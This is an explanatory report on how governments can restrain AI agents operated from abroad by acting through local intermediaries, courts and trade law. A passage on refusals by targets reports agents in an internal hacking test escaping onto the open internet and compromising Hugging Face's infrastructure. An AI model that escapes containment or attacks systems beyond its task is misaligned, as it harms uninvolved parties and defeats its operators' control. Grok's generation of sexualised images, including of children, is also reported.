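# Governing AI agents run from abroad through networks, cloud services and payments

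## What does an AI agent run from abroad depend on in the country it reaches?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, websites and accounts. It can book a flight, for example, where a chatbot might just list the options. Because agents work over the internet, a company can run one from offices and servers in one country while the people it serves or harms live in another. Courts and regulators in the second country often have no practical way to enforce rules against that company. They can enforce them against local internet providers, banks and websites, and an agent usually needs some of these to act there. Governments have tried to enforce their rules on foreign websites through local firms since the early years of the web. Whether this works on agents depends largely on what each agent needs locally.

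The operator of an agent is the person or company that runs it and can change or stop it. The home state is the country whose law applies directly to the operator, and the receiving state is the country where the agent has users or effects. An intermediary is a firm between operator and user, such as an internet provider, an app store, a bank, a website or a cloud host (a company that rents out servers).

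Scholars define "agent" slightly differently. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, use it for systems that independently take actions towards complex goals with limited human oversight. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish the user, who sets the goal, from the software, which picks the means, calls on other AI systems and tools, and acts directly on outside systems, including by making payments. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a test for real products. Among other things, a product had to reliably make at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program) on its own from a general instruction, and be able to change things on a computer.

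The index covers 30 products. Developers incorporated in the United States make 21 of them and developers incorporated in China make five, so for most of the world the well-known agents are foreign. Seven of the 30 advertise tasks such as filling in forms, ordering and booking. The index admits only products with a large following or a prominent company behind them, so it can't be used to estimate the number of small operators.

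### The model and the program around it

An agent consists of a model and a program that runs it. The model only produces output. When an agent "sends an email", the model outputs a request and the program, which holds the email account, carries it out. The legal scholar Oren Perez concludes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures, such as revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection, will halt it whatever the model produces.

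The model is much harder to control. A trained model consists of weights, numbers set during training and stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy can run it. Copies work as well as the original, cost almost nothing to make, and are unaffected when another copy is deleted. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can still cut off all users at once. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from two of its models and the company had no way to sort its users by nationality. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, has permanently given up that option.

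Large models need a lot of specialised hardware, so some researchers have looked to the firms that rent it out. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, Egan and Heim want the US government to make these firms verify who each customer is, a requirement known as "know your customer". The paper also cites Alexander, who argues that efficient and capable open-weight models have made this kind of control partly obsolete, because people can run these models without going through a few big cloud companies. If Alexander is right, a government that wants to restrain an agent has to look beyond the model and its host to the accounts, connections and money the agent uses.

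### Booking a trip

Suppose a woman in Santiago, Chile, uses a shopping agent operated by a company in Singapore. Chile is the receiving state and Singapore the home state. The company has no model of its own and pays an American company for access to one. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index also rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The woman types in a request for a return flight to Punta Arenas and two nights in a hotel, for at most 400,000 pesos. Her request then goes through seven steps.

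1. The app. She installed it from the store on her phone, which Apple or Google runs. Either company does business in Chile and can remove an app from the Chilean store while leaving it up elsewhere. Removal mainly stops new downloads; the copy on her phone will go on working for a time, and the operator may offer the same service on a website.
2. The internet provider. Her request leaves through a Chilean telephone or broadband company. That company can stop traffic to the operator's addresses, which makes a network block. She may be able to get round it with a VPN, a service that carries her traffic to a server in another country first.
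3. The operator's server. The program receives the request in Singapore. No Chilean firm can refuse here, unless the operator rents a server in Chile to cut delays. The operator can turn her away itself by a geoblock, a refusal to serve users who appear to be in a given country.
4. The model provider. The program forwards the request to the American company, whose model returns an action such as a search for certain dates. Program and model repeat this exchange many times in the course of one task. Again no Chilean firm stands in the way. The American provider can cut the operator off, but the government best placed to make it do so is in Washington.
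5. The target website. The program opens the site of a Chilean airline, then a hotel's. Either business can turn it away, if it can tell the program from a human customer.
6. The login. The program signs in to her account with the airline, and the airline sends a one-time code to her phone or email. The airline can suspend the account. Her phone company carries the code, and could in principle decline to.
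7. The payment. The airline and the hotel charge her card, and the Chilean bank that issued it approves or declines. If she pays the operator a monthly fee with the same card, the bank can decline that as well.

So Chile has a firm within reach at five of the seven steps. Whether Chilean law lets the government order each firm to refuse, and what a refusal would achieve, are separate questions.

The traffic in this example crosses the Chilean border twice. The woman's request goes out through her internet provider, and the program comes back in as a visitor to the airline's website. A network block on her side stops her request but does not block the program's access to the website, so if she reaches Singapore by another route, the airline will see the same visitor as before. Some agents run in a browser on the user's own device, so their visits come from the user's address and look like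 the user's own. Staufer and colleagues found six products that present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

The steps also differ in how easily an agent can replace them. If one airline refuses, the agent can try another, or a travel agency that sells the same seat. Perez notes more generally that when an agent loses access to one tool, it may retry, use another tool or send the task through a different channel. The woman's bank is harder to replace, since she probably has only one or two cards and nearly every seller on her route will want to charge one of them. A chokepoint is an intermediary, or a small group of them, that an activity can avoid only with great difficulty or expense. The bank comes closer to being one than any single website does, though less so if the customer can pay by some other means.

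Websites may also refuse agents for their own reasons. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), platforms may block all outside agents to push users towards the platforms' own. A local firm that blocks a foreign agent is therefore not necessarily enforcing a law.

Perez observes that halting an agent does not undo messages already sent, orders placed or records changed. Once the airline has issued the ticket, blocking the agent the next morning will not cancel it.

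### Elephants, mice and points of control

The idea of reaching a distant actor through nearby firms is older than AI. Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) disputed the view, held by many writers on the internet in the 1990s, that national law could not govern it because anyone could send forbidden material into a country from beyond its reach. He imagined a Seattle company that sells a digital copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to a customer in Singapore, where the sale is a crime. Singapore can pass any law it likes, but in general it can enforce the law only against people who have a presence or assets on its territory, people against whom it can win a judgment that a foreign court will carry out, and people it can extradite. Most foreign sellers fall into none of these groups, but Goldsmith argued that local rules still affect them to the extent that they depend on service providers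 inside the country.

Governments can still make rules that they cannot always enforce abroad. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, and systems whose outputs people use in the EU. The EU can therefore claim authority over an operator in Singapore, but it has nothing to seize if the operator has no office, money or customers' payments in the EU.

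*Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) builds on the argument about local providers by identifying five points where a government can apply pressure as data travels: the source, the source's internet provider, the networks in the middle, the recipient's provider and the recipient. The source bears the clearest legal responsibility, but it may be hard to identify, and if it is far away it may ignore a judgment. Its provider may be just as far away, and pressure on well-known hosts drives the activity to obscure ones. Zittrain therefore focused on a Pennsylvania law under which the state's attorney general could obtain a court order requiring internet providers to block residents' access to illegal pornography. He thought the scheme was unwieldy and open to constitutional challenge, but expected the general strategy to work.

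In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Goldsmith and Wu (2006) make the broader historical case that governments still rule the internet through coercion and control over local intermediaries, as Movius (2007) summarises in a review. Their leading example is a French order that Yahoo keep French users away from Nazi material. A US federal court was unwilling to enforce the order, as Zittrain notes, but Yahoo took the material down anyway, for users everywhere. Movius objects that Yahoo's response showed a company yielding to the strictest law, rather than the tidy system of national borders that the book celebrates. She also objects that the book passes too quickly over people who evade controls, on the ground that "governmental controls need not be perfect to be effective". This second objection matters for agents because a block that most people never bother to evade may be good enough for a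 gambling site but useless against a program that can break into computers, where a single evasion does the damage.

Writers now use "points of control" more widely than Zittrain did. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) defines them as places in the internet's architecture and governance that let their holders restrict or shape the flow of information. A point of control may lie in another country. In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that US intelligence was intercepting traffic at the American cable stations through which most Brazilian data passed on its way to Europe. Brazil then sped up work on a direct cable to Europe. Many countries are in a similar position with agents, because the model provider in step four is so often American.

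How well any of this works depends on the operator. Peter Swire's *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy* (1998) divides the organisations that law tries to reach on the internet into elephants and mice. Elephants are large organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful, but they cannot hide and will mostly have to comply. Mice are small and mobile, like a pirate site that moves offshore or reopens as soon as its host removes it. Stopping one is hard, and there are usually others. Swire's *Elephants and mice revisited* (2005) notes that far fewer conflicts between national laws had reached the courts than the number of cross-border encounters would suggest, partly because courts often lack jurisdiction over the defendant.

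What Chile can do about the shopping agent depends on who operates it. If the operator has a Chilean subsidiary and a brand to protect, a letter from the regulator may be enough, without involving the internet providers. If the operator is three people with rented servers, a letter will do nothing, and Chile can act only through the phone company, the airline and the bank.

### Agents with a shorter chain

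The shopping agent is a favourable case for Chile because it has a Chilean customer, and most of the firms in the chain are there to serve her. Much of that chain is missing when a foreign agent has no Chilean user. Such an agent may still collect information about Chileans, send them fraudulent messages, post false reviews of Chilean shops or probe the computers of a Chilean hospital. Reed and colleagues call the people affected "recipients", meaning those who experience an AI system's action without having had any part in producing it. In these cases, an app store has no app to remove and a bank has no customer's card to decline. The agent still has to reach a system in Chile, such as a website, a mail service or a telephone network, and whoever runs that system can refuse it. The agent may also need accounts there, which the provider can close.

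An incident in July 2026 illustrates such a refusal. During an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped onto the open internet, Perez reports, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which was neither the agents' user nor their operator, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only four days later. Both companies are American, so no border was an obstacle, but the episode suggests that a target can act before anyone has identified the operator, which matters when the operator is abroad. Hugging Face had the skill to notice the intrusion, though, and a small hotel or a municipal office may not.

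An open-weight agent that a resident runs at home removes a different set of links. Suppose a man in Valparaíso downloads a foreign model's weights and the agent software to run it. Seven of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed publish the code of their agent software. Once he has the files, he needs no app store, foreign server or model provider, and a network block comes too late. He is now the operator, so if his agent books trips within Chile, Chile is both the home state and the receiving state. The agent still depends on the websites, the login and the bank, and on the man himself, who has a fixed address and assets that a court can reach.

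That makes him the easiest operator to govern in principle, but Chile would have to find him and everyone else who had done the same. Two decades ago, Zittrain wrote that individuals are hard to regulate because they have no compliance department to warn them and see little reason to stop when many others are doing the same thing. He compared this with taxation. An American state readily collects sales tax from merchants, but residents mostly don't pay the matching tax they owe on goods from out-of-state sellers. When people run agents at home, the state has no equivalent of the merchant to regulate.

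The hardest case is an agent run by a hostile state. Goldsmith's three routes are all likely to fail because the operator keeps no assets where the receiving state could seize them, its courts will not enforce a foreign judgment, and its government will not extradite its staff. Commercial model providers may refuse to serve the operator, but it can train a model or download an open-weight one and run it in its own data centres. The operator has the resources of Swire's elephants but hides like his mice, so it does not quite fit either category. Swire conceded in 2005 that his earlier list of internet disputes had almost entirely missed cybercrime and computer security.

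A hostile state's agent has to reach its target over somebody's network. It may rent servers in a third country, where cloud hosts can cut it off, or use accounts it has stolen or opened under false names. Inside the receiving state, the firms that can hinder it by refusing access are those it attacks and those whose connections and accounts it uses to reach them.

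## What may a state lawfully order intermediaries to do?

The gap Goldsmith described between making rules for conduct abroad and enforcing them there also exists in international law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its own laws to events abroad. Chile may therefore make it an offence for a company in Singapore to run a shopping agent that deceives Chileans, but it may not send officers to Singapore to switch off the server. An order to a Chilean bank or phone company raises no such difficulty, because Chile is using its power at home. Chile's own law and the human rights and trade treaties it has joined limit what it may order.

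A government usually needs a statute to act through local firms. The European Union, China and the United Kingdom each have one that could apply to some AI agents. These laws differ in what the operator must have done, which firms the government can order to act, and whether a judge must approve.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act reaches foreign providers through Article 2. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current wording. The provider is broadly the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name. For the shopping agent, that is the operator in Singapore. The Act has no separate category for agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The paper adds that when an agent is built on another company's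 model, regulators have both the model and the agent to supervise, often with a different company answerable for each.

The power to block comes from product-safety law. Regulation 2019/1020 sets out what national market surveillance authorities, which check goods on sale, may do about products that break EU rules. Article 74 of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, applies the regulation to AI systems as if they were products. An authority can demand documents, obtain samples under a cover identity, order the provider to correct a fault, and prohibit or recall the system.

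Blocking comes last on that list. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex (2024), Article 14(4)(k) applies only where an authority has no other effective means of eliminating a serious risk. The authority must first require that content referring to the product be removed from an "online interface", such as a website or app, or that a warning be displayed there. If that request fails, it may require providers of online services to restrict access to the interface, and they may ask a third party to do so.

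The drafters evidently had dangerous goods in mind. An authority that finds a faulty heater in a web shop can have the listing removed, and if the shop refuses, it can have the shop blocked. People use an agent through its website or app, so restricting access to either would cut off the users who rely on it. An authority could apparently order internet providers and app stores to restrict access, but not clearly banks, because declining a payment does not restrict access to a website.

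An authority must use all these powers proportionately and in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and national law on freedom of expression. Member states may require it to go to court first. The authority must give reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

Which authority acts depends on who made the model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, makes the European Commission's AI Office exclusively responsible where the same company or group developed both the model and the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) makes some exceptions, such as systems in regulated products, and adds systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Over the systems in its remit, the AI Office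 holds all the Article 14(4) powers, including the power to have access restricted. It would normally be responsible for an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. The Singaporean shopping agent runs on another company's model, so national authorities would remain responsible for it, each in its own market.

The power to enforce the AI Act took effect before many of the duties it could be used to enforce. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content have applied since then, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though generative systems already on the market had four more months to start marking their output. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material followed on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission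 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The much heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Two examples from Nannini and colleagues illustrate the gap. A customer-service agent's main obligation is to disclose that it is an AI, so an authority can already act if it poses as a person, but would struggle to classify that as a serious risk. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but an authority can't yet accuse its provider of breaching the high-risk duties. In the meantime, Regulation 2019/1020 might cover an agent that gives dangerous medical advice, because it allows measures against a product that endangers its users' health or safety even if it breaks no specific rule.

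### China's rules on foreign AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to that public. Article 20 applies when a service from outside the mainland does not comply with Chinese laws, administrative regulations or the Interim Measures. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then notifies the relevant institutions, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to deal with the service.

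This procedure is much shorter than the EU's. Any breach is enough, and the article doesn't require a serious risk, an earlier request to the operator or a court hearing. It doesn't name the institutions, so the regulator could presumably turn to a telecoms company, an app store or a cloud host. The phrase "other necessary measures" is broad enough to include measures that nobody foresaw in 2023. An agent that writes messages or reports for Chinese users fits the definition of a generative service quite easily. An agent that has no users in China and only collects data from Chinese websites probably does not, though other Chinese laws on data and network security may apply.

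Article 20 is also so broad that it gives a foreign operator little idea of what would be enough to avoid a block. The British system is far more explicit about this, and the result has disappointed many of its supporters.

### Court orders in the United Kingdom

The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and sites that publish pornography. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it and can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. To make other firms withdraw from a service, however, Ofcom must obtain a court order, which it calls a business disruption measure.

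A service restriction order, under section 144, applies to firms that support the service without carrying its traffic, such as payment providers, advertising networks and search engines. An access restriction order, under section 146, applies to firms through which people reach the service, and the Act names internet providers and app stores. Ofcom can seek an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, or would be unlikely to prevent it.

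Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), a court's order must be proportionate to the risk of harm, and the judge must consider the rights of the provider, the firm receiving the order and the service's UK users. The order must have an end date and, as far as possible, affect only UK users and not their access to other internet services. It can still be drastic, since a court may require a firm to end a contract and may act without notifying anyone beforehand.

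The class of firms is also wide. An "access facility" is any service, infrastructure or apparatus that enables users to reach the regulated service, if its provider can impede UK users' access. A cloud host that runs an agent's servers could arguably qualify. The firm may be outside the UK, though an order against a foreign host raises the same difficulty that led the government to turn to intermediaries.

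For AI agents, the first question is whether the Act covers them. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), a chatbot falls outside it if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. This kept Ofcom from investigating the standalone version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, over illegal images, although it could investigate Grok's use on the social network X. Parliament has since given ministers the power to bring more chatbots within the Act, and Linklaters expected the regulations by the end of 2026.

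The shopping agent might already count as a search service because it searches several websites. But the Act's duties mostly concern illegal content and material harmful to children, so Ofcom could not use them against an agent for buying the wrong ticket or guessing a password.

### The suicide forum

Ofcom came close to using its blocking powers in a case that involved no AI. The first service it investigated under the Act was a suicide discussion forum, which it has not named. The forum's provider is based in the United States, and the forum has reportedly been linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. Ofcom found illegal material on it that encouraged or assisted suicide, some of which the provider itself had pinned or reposted.

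*Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) describes how a geoblock that the provider introduced during the investigation failed to keep out all UK users. The block covered the forum at two web addresses, but the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, showed that a third copy was open to anyone in the UK. That copy later went offline, but people with existing accounts could still log in from the UK without a VPN. Ofcom concluded from these gaps that the forum still had links with the UK and remained subject to the Act. In May 2026 it fined the provider £950,000, gave it ten working days to comply and began preparing an application to court.

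The provider then closed the login route, but it did not pay the fine by the 12 June deadline. On 20 July, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no legal options left, including a court-ordered block. The Act covers a service only so far as people use it in the UK or it affects UK users, and the geoblock now kept out the vast majority of UK users. A few registered users could still get in for technical reasons that did not appear to be the provider's doing, and anyone could try a VPN, but Ofcom could not identify any further change that would keep out more people in the UK without affecting users elsewhere.

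A court can order a block only while a breach continues. Proof that a site poses a significant risk of harm is not enough, nor is an unpaid fine. Ofcom also looked into a conditional order that would take effect automatically if the geoblock came down, but found that the Act has no mechanism for one. Criminal charges were not an option either because, as Antoniou explains, prosecutors cannot bring them over breaches for which Ofcom has already imposed a fine.

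Ofcom got some help without a court order. Major search engines removed their links to the forum, and Ofcom wrote to internet providers to confirm that its guidance on treating all traffic equally did not stop them from using their content filters to block suicide material.

The threat of a fine and a block led an American provider that showed no wish to cooperate to shut out nearly all its UK users, though many campaigners see the case as a plain failure. A block by internet providers would have achieved roughly the same result, and users could get round either restriction with a VPN. But the provider controls its geoblock and can lift it at any time, and Ofcom would then have to show a fresh breach before it could go to court.

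The operator of an AI agent could follow the same course. It could block British users by their internet addresses, ignore the fine and leave Ofcom with no continuing breach to take to a judge. Like a network block, the geoblock would not stop the agent itself from visiting British websites. Section 146 would not help, because it allows only steps that impede UK users' access to a service, not the service's access to the UK. An access restriction order would therefore not stop an agent abroad that has no British users but sends fraudulent messages to British pensioners.

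### Unpaid fines

The forum is typical of foreign providers in not having paid. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee dated 6 October 2026, reports that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. Most of the money is owed from abroad. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reports £6.1 million in fines between April 2025 and June 2026 on companies that are outside the UK or do not state where they are.

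If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) describes a search for people and property in other countries if the company has no UK assets, but a foreign court may not recognise the British judgment. Some providers have set up in places where the company register reveals little about their owners.

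The figures are better evidence about small companies than large ones. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, says early enforcement concentrated on smaller, riskier services, the vast majority of them overseas, and he expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. In Swire's terms, these smaller services are "mice" and Google is an "elephant". Google has far more to lose from ignoring a fine because it has offices and customers in London.

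A company may also change its conduct without paying its fine. AVS, which runs at least 18 pornography sites, was fined £1 million in December 2025 for not checking users' ages. By 17 December it had introduced age checks on all the sites under investigation (Ofcom, *Enforcing the Online Safety Act*, 2025), but by March 2026 it had still not paid (MLex, *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine*, 2026). Another pornography provider introduced age checks before Ofcom (2026) announced a £730,000 fine in September. Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, told the radio station LBC that the regulator measures success by outcomes, not by the amount it recovers.

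Ofcom naturally publicises the cases in which a company gave in, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies do. They do show that an uncollected fine can have some effect, possibly because the company fears what may follow. A pornography site needs advertisers, card payments and British visitors, and an order could cut off all three. An operator that earns nothing in the UK has much less reason to worry.

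4chan, an American message board, argued that Ofcom had no grounds to enforce the Online Safety Act overseas and that doing so violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom’s first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom rejected the first argument in more than a page of its decision and answered the second by pointing out that the First Amendment binds only the American government.

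Ofcom is right that the First Amendment does not bind it, but it may be unable to collect its fine from 4chan even if British law applies. To collect from a company whose assets are all in the United States, Ofcom would probably need an American court. The First Amendment does bind American courts, and they traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. Ofcom can still seek an order against firms in Britain, and RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* lists payment providers, advertisers and internet providers among the possible targets.

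### Stronger powers to block

Smith (2026) notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that the Act's supporters consider its enforcement ineffective, while its critics complain of over-removal of users' posts and harm to small, low-risk forums. He adds that American politicians see British and EU online safety laws as overreach. He attributes much of the slow enforcement to the Act's design, because a regulator with broad powers needs procedural safeguards, which take time.

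Griffiths put several proposals for changing the law to the Lords committee. Ofcom would no longer have to show a continuing breach, so it could seek an order in advance against a site that has geoblocked UK users but could easily return. Failure to pay a fine would be enough for an order. Urgent interim orders would require only grounds to suspect a breach. The law would confirm that courts can issue "dynamic" orders, which extend to new copies of a site without another hearing. The committee might also consider letting Ofcom direct a provider to act in an emergency without going to court.

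Dynamic orders would matter most for agents, since an operator can move the same software to a new address in minutes. The proposal on unpaid fines is harder to defend, because it would let a court block a service that now obeys the law in order to make its owner pay a fine for past violations, and users who had done nothing wrong would lose access. Advance orders are easier to defend, because a block added to a working geoblock would take little away from anyone and would stop the provider from reopening the site at will. In either case, a judge would have to weigh the block against the rights of the service's users, and there is a good deal of European human-rights law on that question.

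### Blocks that hit the wrong sites

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict this freedom only through a clear law, for a legitimate purpose, and as far as necessary in a democratic society. The Convention binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including the UK and every EU country. Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights deal with blocks that affected people who had nothing to do with the offence.

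In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website on Google Sites, a hosting service, because its owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk. The telecommunications authority advised that this was technically possible only by blocking all of Google Sites. The court agreed, and Yıldırım, a doctoral student, could no longer reach the separate Google site where he kept his academic work. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. Turkish law had no strict framework for such orders, and the Turkish court had relied on the authority's advice without examining whether a narrower measure would be enough.

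In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), Kharitonov ran a news site about electronic publishing on the servers of an American hosting company, which gave many customers' sites the same IP address. Russian authorities blocked that address because another customer's site carried folk tales about cannabis, which made Kharitonov's site inaccessible too. The judges again found a violation. Russian law did not require officials to check whether other sites shared an address before blocking it, or to notify those sites' owners, and the Russian courts had not weighed the damage to Kharitonov.

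Agents make this kind of mistake more likely because a small operator typically rents cloud servers, and the addresses it uses may belong to other customers an hour later. If a state told its networks to drop all traffic from an address because an agent had used it to attack a hospital, it could also cut off an accounting program or a charity's website. The safeguards in section 146 of the British Act, including its limits on affecting other internet services, seem to respond directly to these judgments. The EU regulation achieves something similar in more general terms, through proportionality and the Charter.

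Both cases were about websites that published content. Blocking an agent that finds and summarises news for its user would restrict access to information in much the same way. The argument is weaker for an agent that pays invoices, and weaker still for one that breaks into computers. Convention rights also do not help operators much in most of the world, which is outside the Council of Europe. Russia itself left the Convention system in 2022. Trade law may offer more protection to an operator whose agent sells a service and publishes nothing, if its government is willing to bring a case.

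### Bans on foreign services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, covers services that a company in one member country sells to customers in another over a network. Each member lists the sectors it opens to foreign suppliers and the conditions it attaches. A ban on a foreign agent breaks the treaty only if it conflicts with those commitments and no exception applies.

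In the leading case, *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda, which had licensed many online casinos, challenged American federal laws that prohibited betting across state and national borders. In 2005 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, found that the United States had, perhaps unintentionally, opened its market for "other recreational services", which included gambling. It held that a complete ban on supplying a service remotely was equivalent to a quota of zero, and the treaty forbids quotas in a sector that a member has opened without limits.

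The United States relied on an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, and the Appellate Body accepted that its laws qualified. The Appellate Body also rejected an earlier finding that the United States should have negotiated with Antigua before imposing a ban. The defence failed at the last stage, where a state must show that it does not discriminate unjustifiably, because a US law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets across state lines.

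The ruling leaves states plenty of room to restrict foreign agents. A government could probably defend a ban on agents that place illegal bets, impersonate officials or leak medical records, because the treaty has exceptions for public order, fraud, privacy and safety, and a separate one for security. It would have trouble defending a block on a Singaporean shopping agent for failing to verify its users if it let a local competitor do the same. It would also have to work out whether the agent's service falls in a sector it had opened to foreign suppliers. Negotiators wrote most of these commitments in the 1990s, and a program that compares flights, buys a ticket and books a hotel might count as a travel agency, a computer service or something that no state listed.

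The penalty for losing a WTO case is modest. After losing to Antigua, the United States moved to withdraw its commitment on gambling rather than change its laws. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend its obligations to American owners of copyrights and other intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can usually stall the case by appealing.

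## What happens when a country blocks a foreign AI service or platform?

A court or regulator may block a service to keep people in the country from using it, or to push the operator to change it in order to get its users back. Many people still reached AI services and social networks that were recently blocked, but most of the operators made some concession within weeks. It is often hard to tell how much the block contributed.

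### Five ways to block a service

When the woman in Santiago opens a website, her phone first requests the site's numerical address, or IP address, from a domain name system (DNS) server, usually run by her internet provider. A government can order providers to give no answer for certain names, or to answer with the address of a warning page. This is cheap and quick, but anyone who gets the site's address elsewhere can still reach it. She only has to change one setting on her phone to use a public DNS server run by Google or by Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for millions of websites.

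Internet providers can also drop all traffic to the service's IP addresses. Switching to a different DNS server doesn't get around this, so the user needs a VPN. However, the operator can move the service to new addresses. The block also affects every other site at the same address, as it did Kharitonov's, and companies such as Cloudflare deliver thousands of customers' pages from the same addresses.

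Inspecting connections is more precise than blocking an address. Encryption hides the content of nearly all web traffic, but the opening message of most connections still carries the site's name in readable form. Equipment at the internet provider can read the name and cut that connection without affecting other sites at the same address. More advanced equipment can recognise the traffic patterns of common VPNs, as China's national filtering system does on a large scale. A newer standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the site's name as well. When Cloudflare switched it on for its customers in 2024, Russia began cutting connections that used it.

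The fourth method is to remove an app from a country's app stores. As in the Chilean example, existing copies and the operator's website keep working, though those copies stop getting updates. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store.

The fifth method is a geoblock by the service. In its simple form, the service checks each visitor's IP address against a database that matches addresses to countries, and a VPN defeats it. An operator can make a geoblock much tighter by using information that no internet provider has, such as the user's phone number, payment card and account history. The operator decides how tight to make it. Ofcom's dealings with the suicide forum were largely a dispute about how many gaps the provider would close.

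### Blocks that took down other sites

Italy's anti-piracy system, Piracy Shield, is the best-documented recent example of blocking that affected the wrong sites and services. The communications regulator, AGCOM, has run it since February 2024, mainly to stop illegal broadcasts of football matches. Rights holders enter the domain names and IP addresses of suspected pirate streams, and internet providers have 30 minutes to block them, with no review by a judge in that time.

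In the system's first month, a rights holder listed an address that belonged to Cloudflare, and Italians lost access to unrelated sites that shared it. In October 2024 a listing covered a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and many Italians could not download their files for several hours. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands later analyzed a leaked copy of the block list and found hundreds of legitimate websites that had been blocked, generally without their owners' knowledge. The pirates had moved to new addresses, but the old ones stayed on the list and caused problems for whoever rented them next.

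AGCOM also wants companies that run public DNS servers to apply its list, which would block the easiest way to get around it. Cloudflare refused, and AGCOM fined it about €14 million in January 2026.

In August 2022 Austrian internet providers carried out a copyright order against 14 sites by blocking 11 Cloudflare IP addresses, and for about two days their customers could not reach thousands of other sites. Russia did far more harm in April 2018, when it tried to block the messaging app Telegram for refusing to give the security service its encryption keys. Telegram moved its traffic to Amazon and Google servers, and the Russian regulator blocked more than 15 million of those companies' addresses. Online shops and other businesses that relied on those servers stopped working, while Telegram stayed available to most Russians. The regulator abandoned the block in June 2020.

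Blocking the IP addresses of an agent's rented servers would carry the same risk on a smaller scale. DNS blocks and traffic inspection are safer for bystanders, provided the blocklist contains the correct domain names.

### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Countries in Southeast Asia were the first to block a major chatbot over the images it produced. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to the social network X that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users quickly found ways to make Grok undress women and children in pictures. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives the companies' account of the timeline alongside outside estimates. One of these, from the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok produced about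 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Regulators in both countries said existing controls were not stopping the spread of fake pornography, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). When the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

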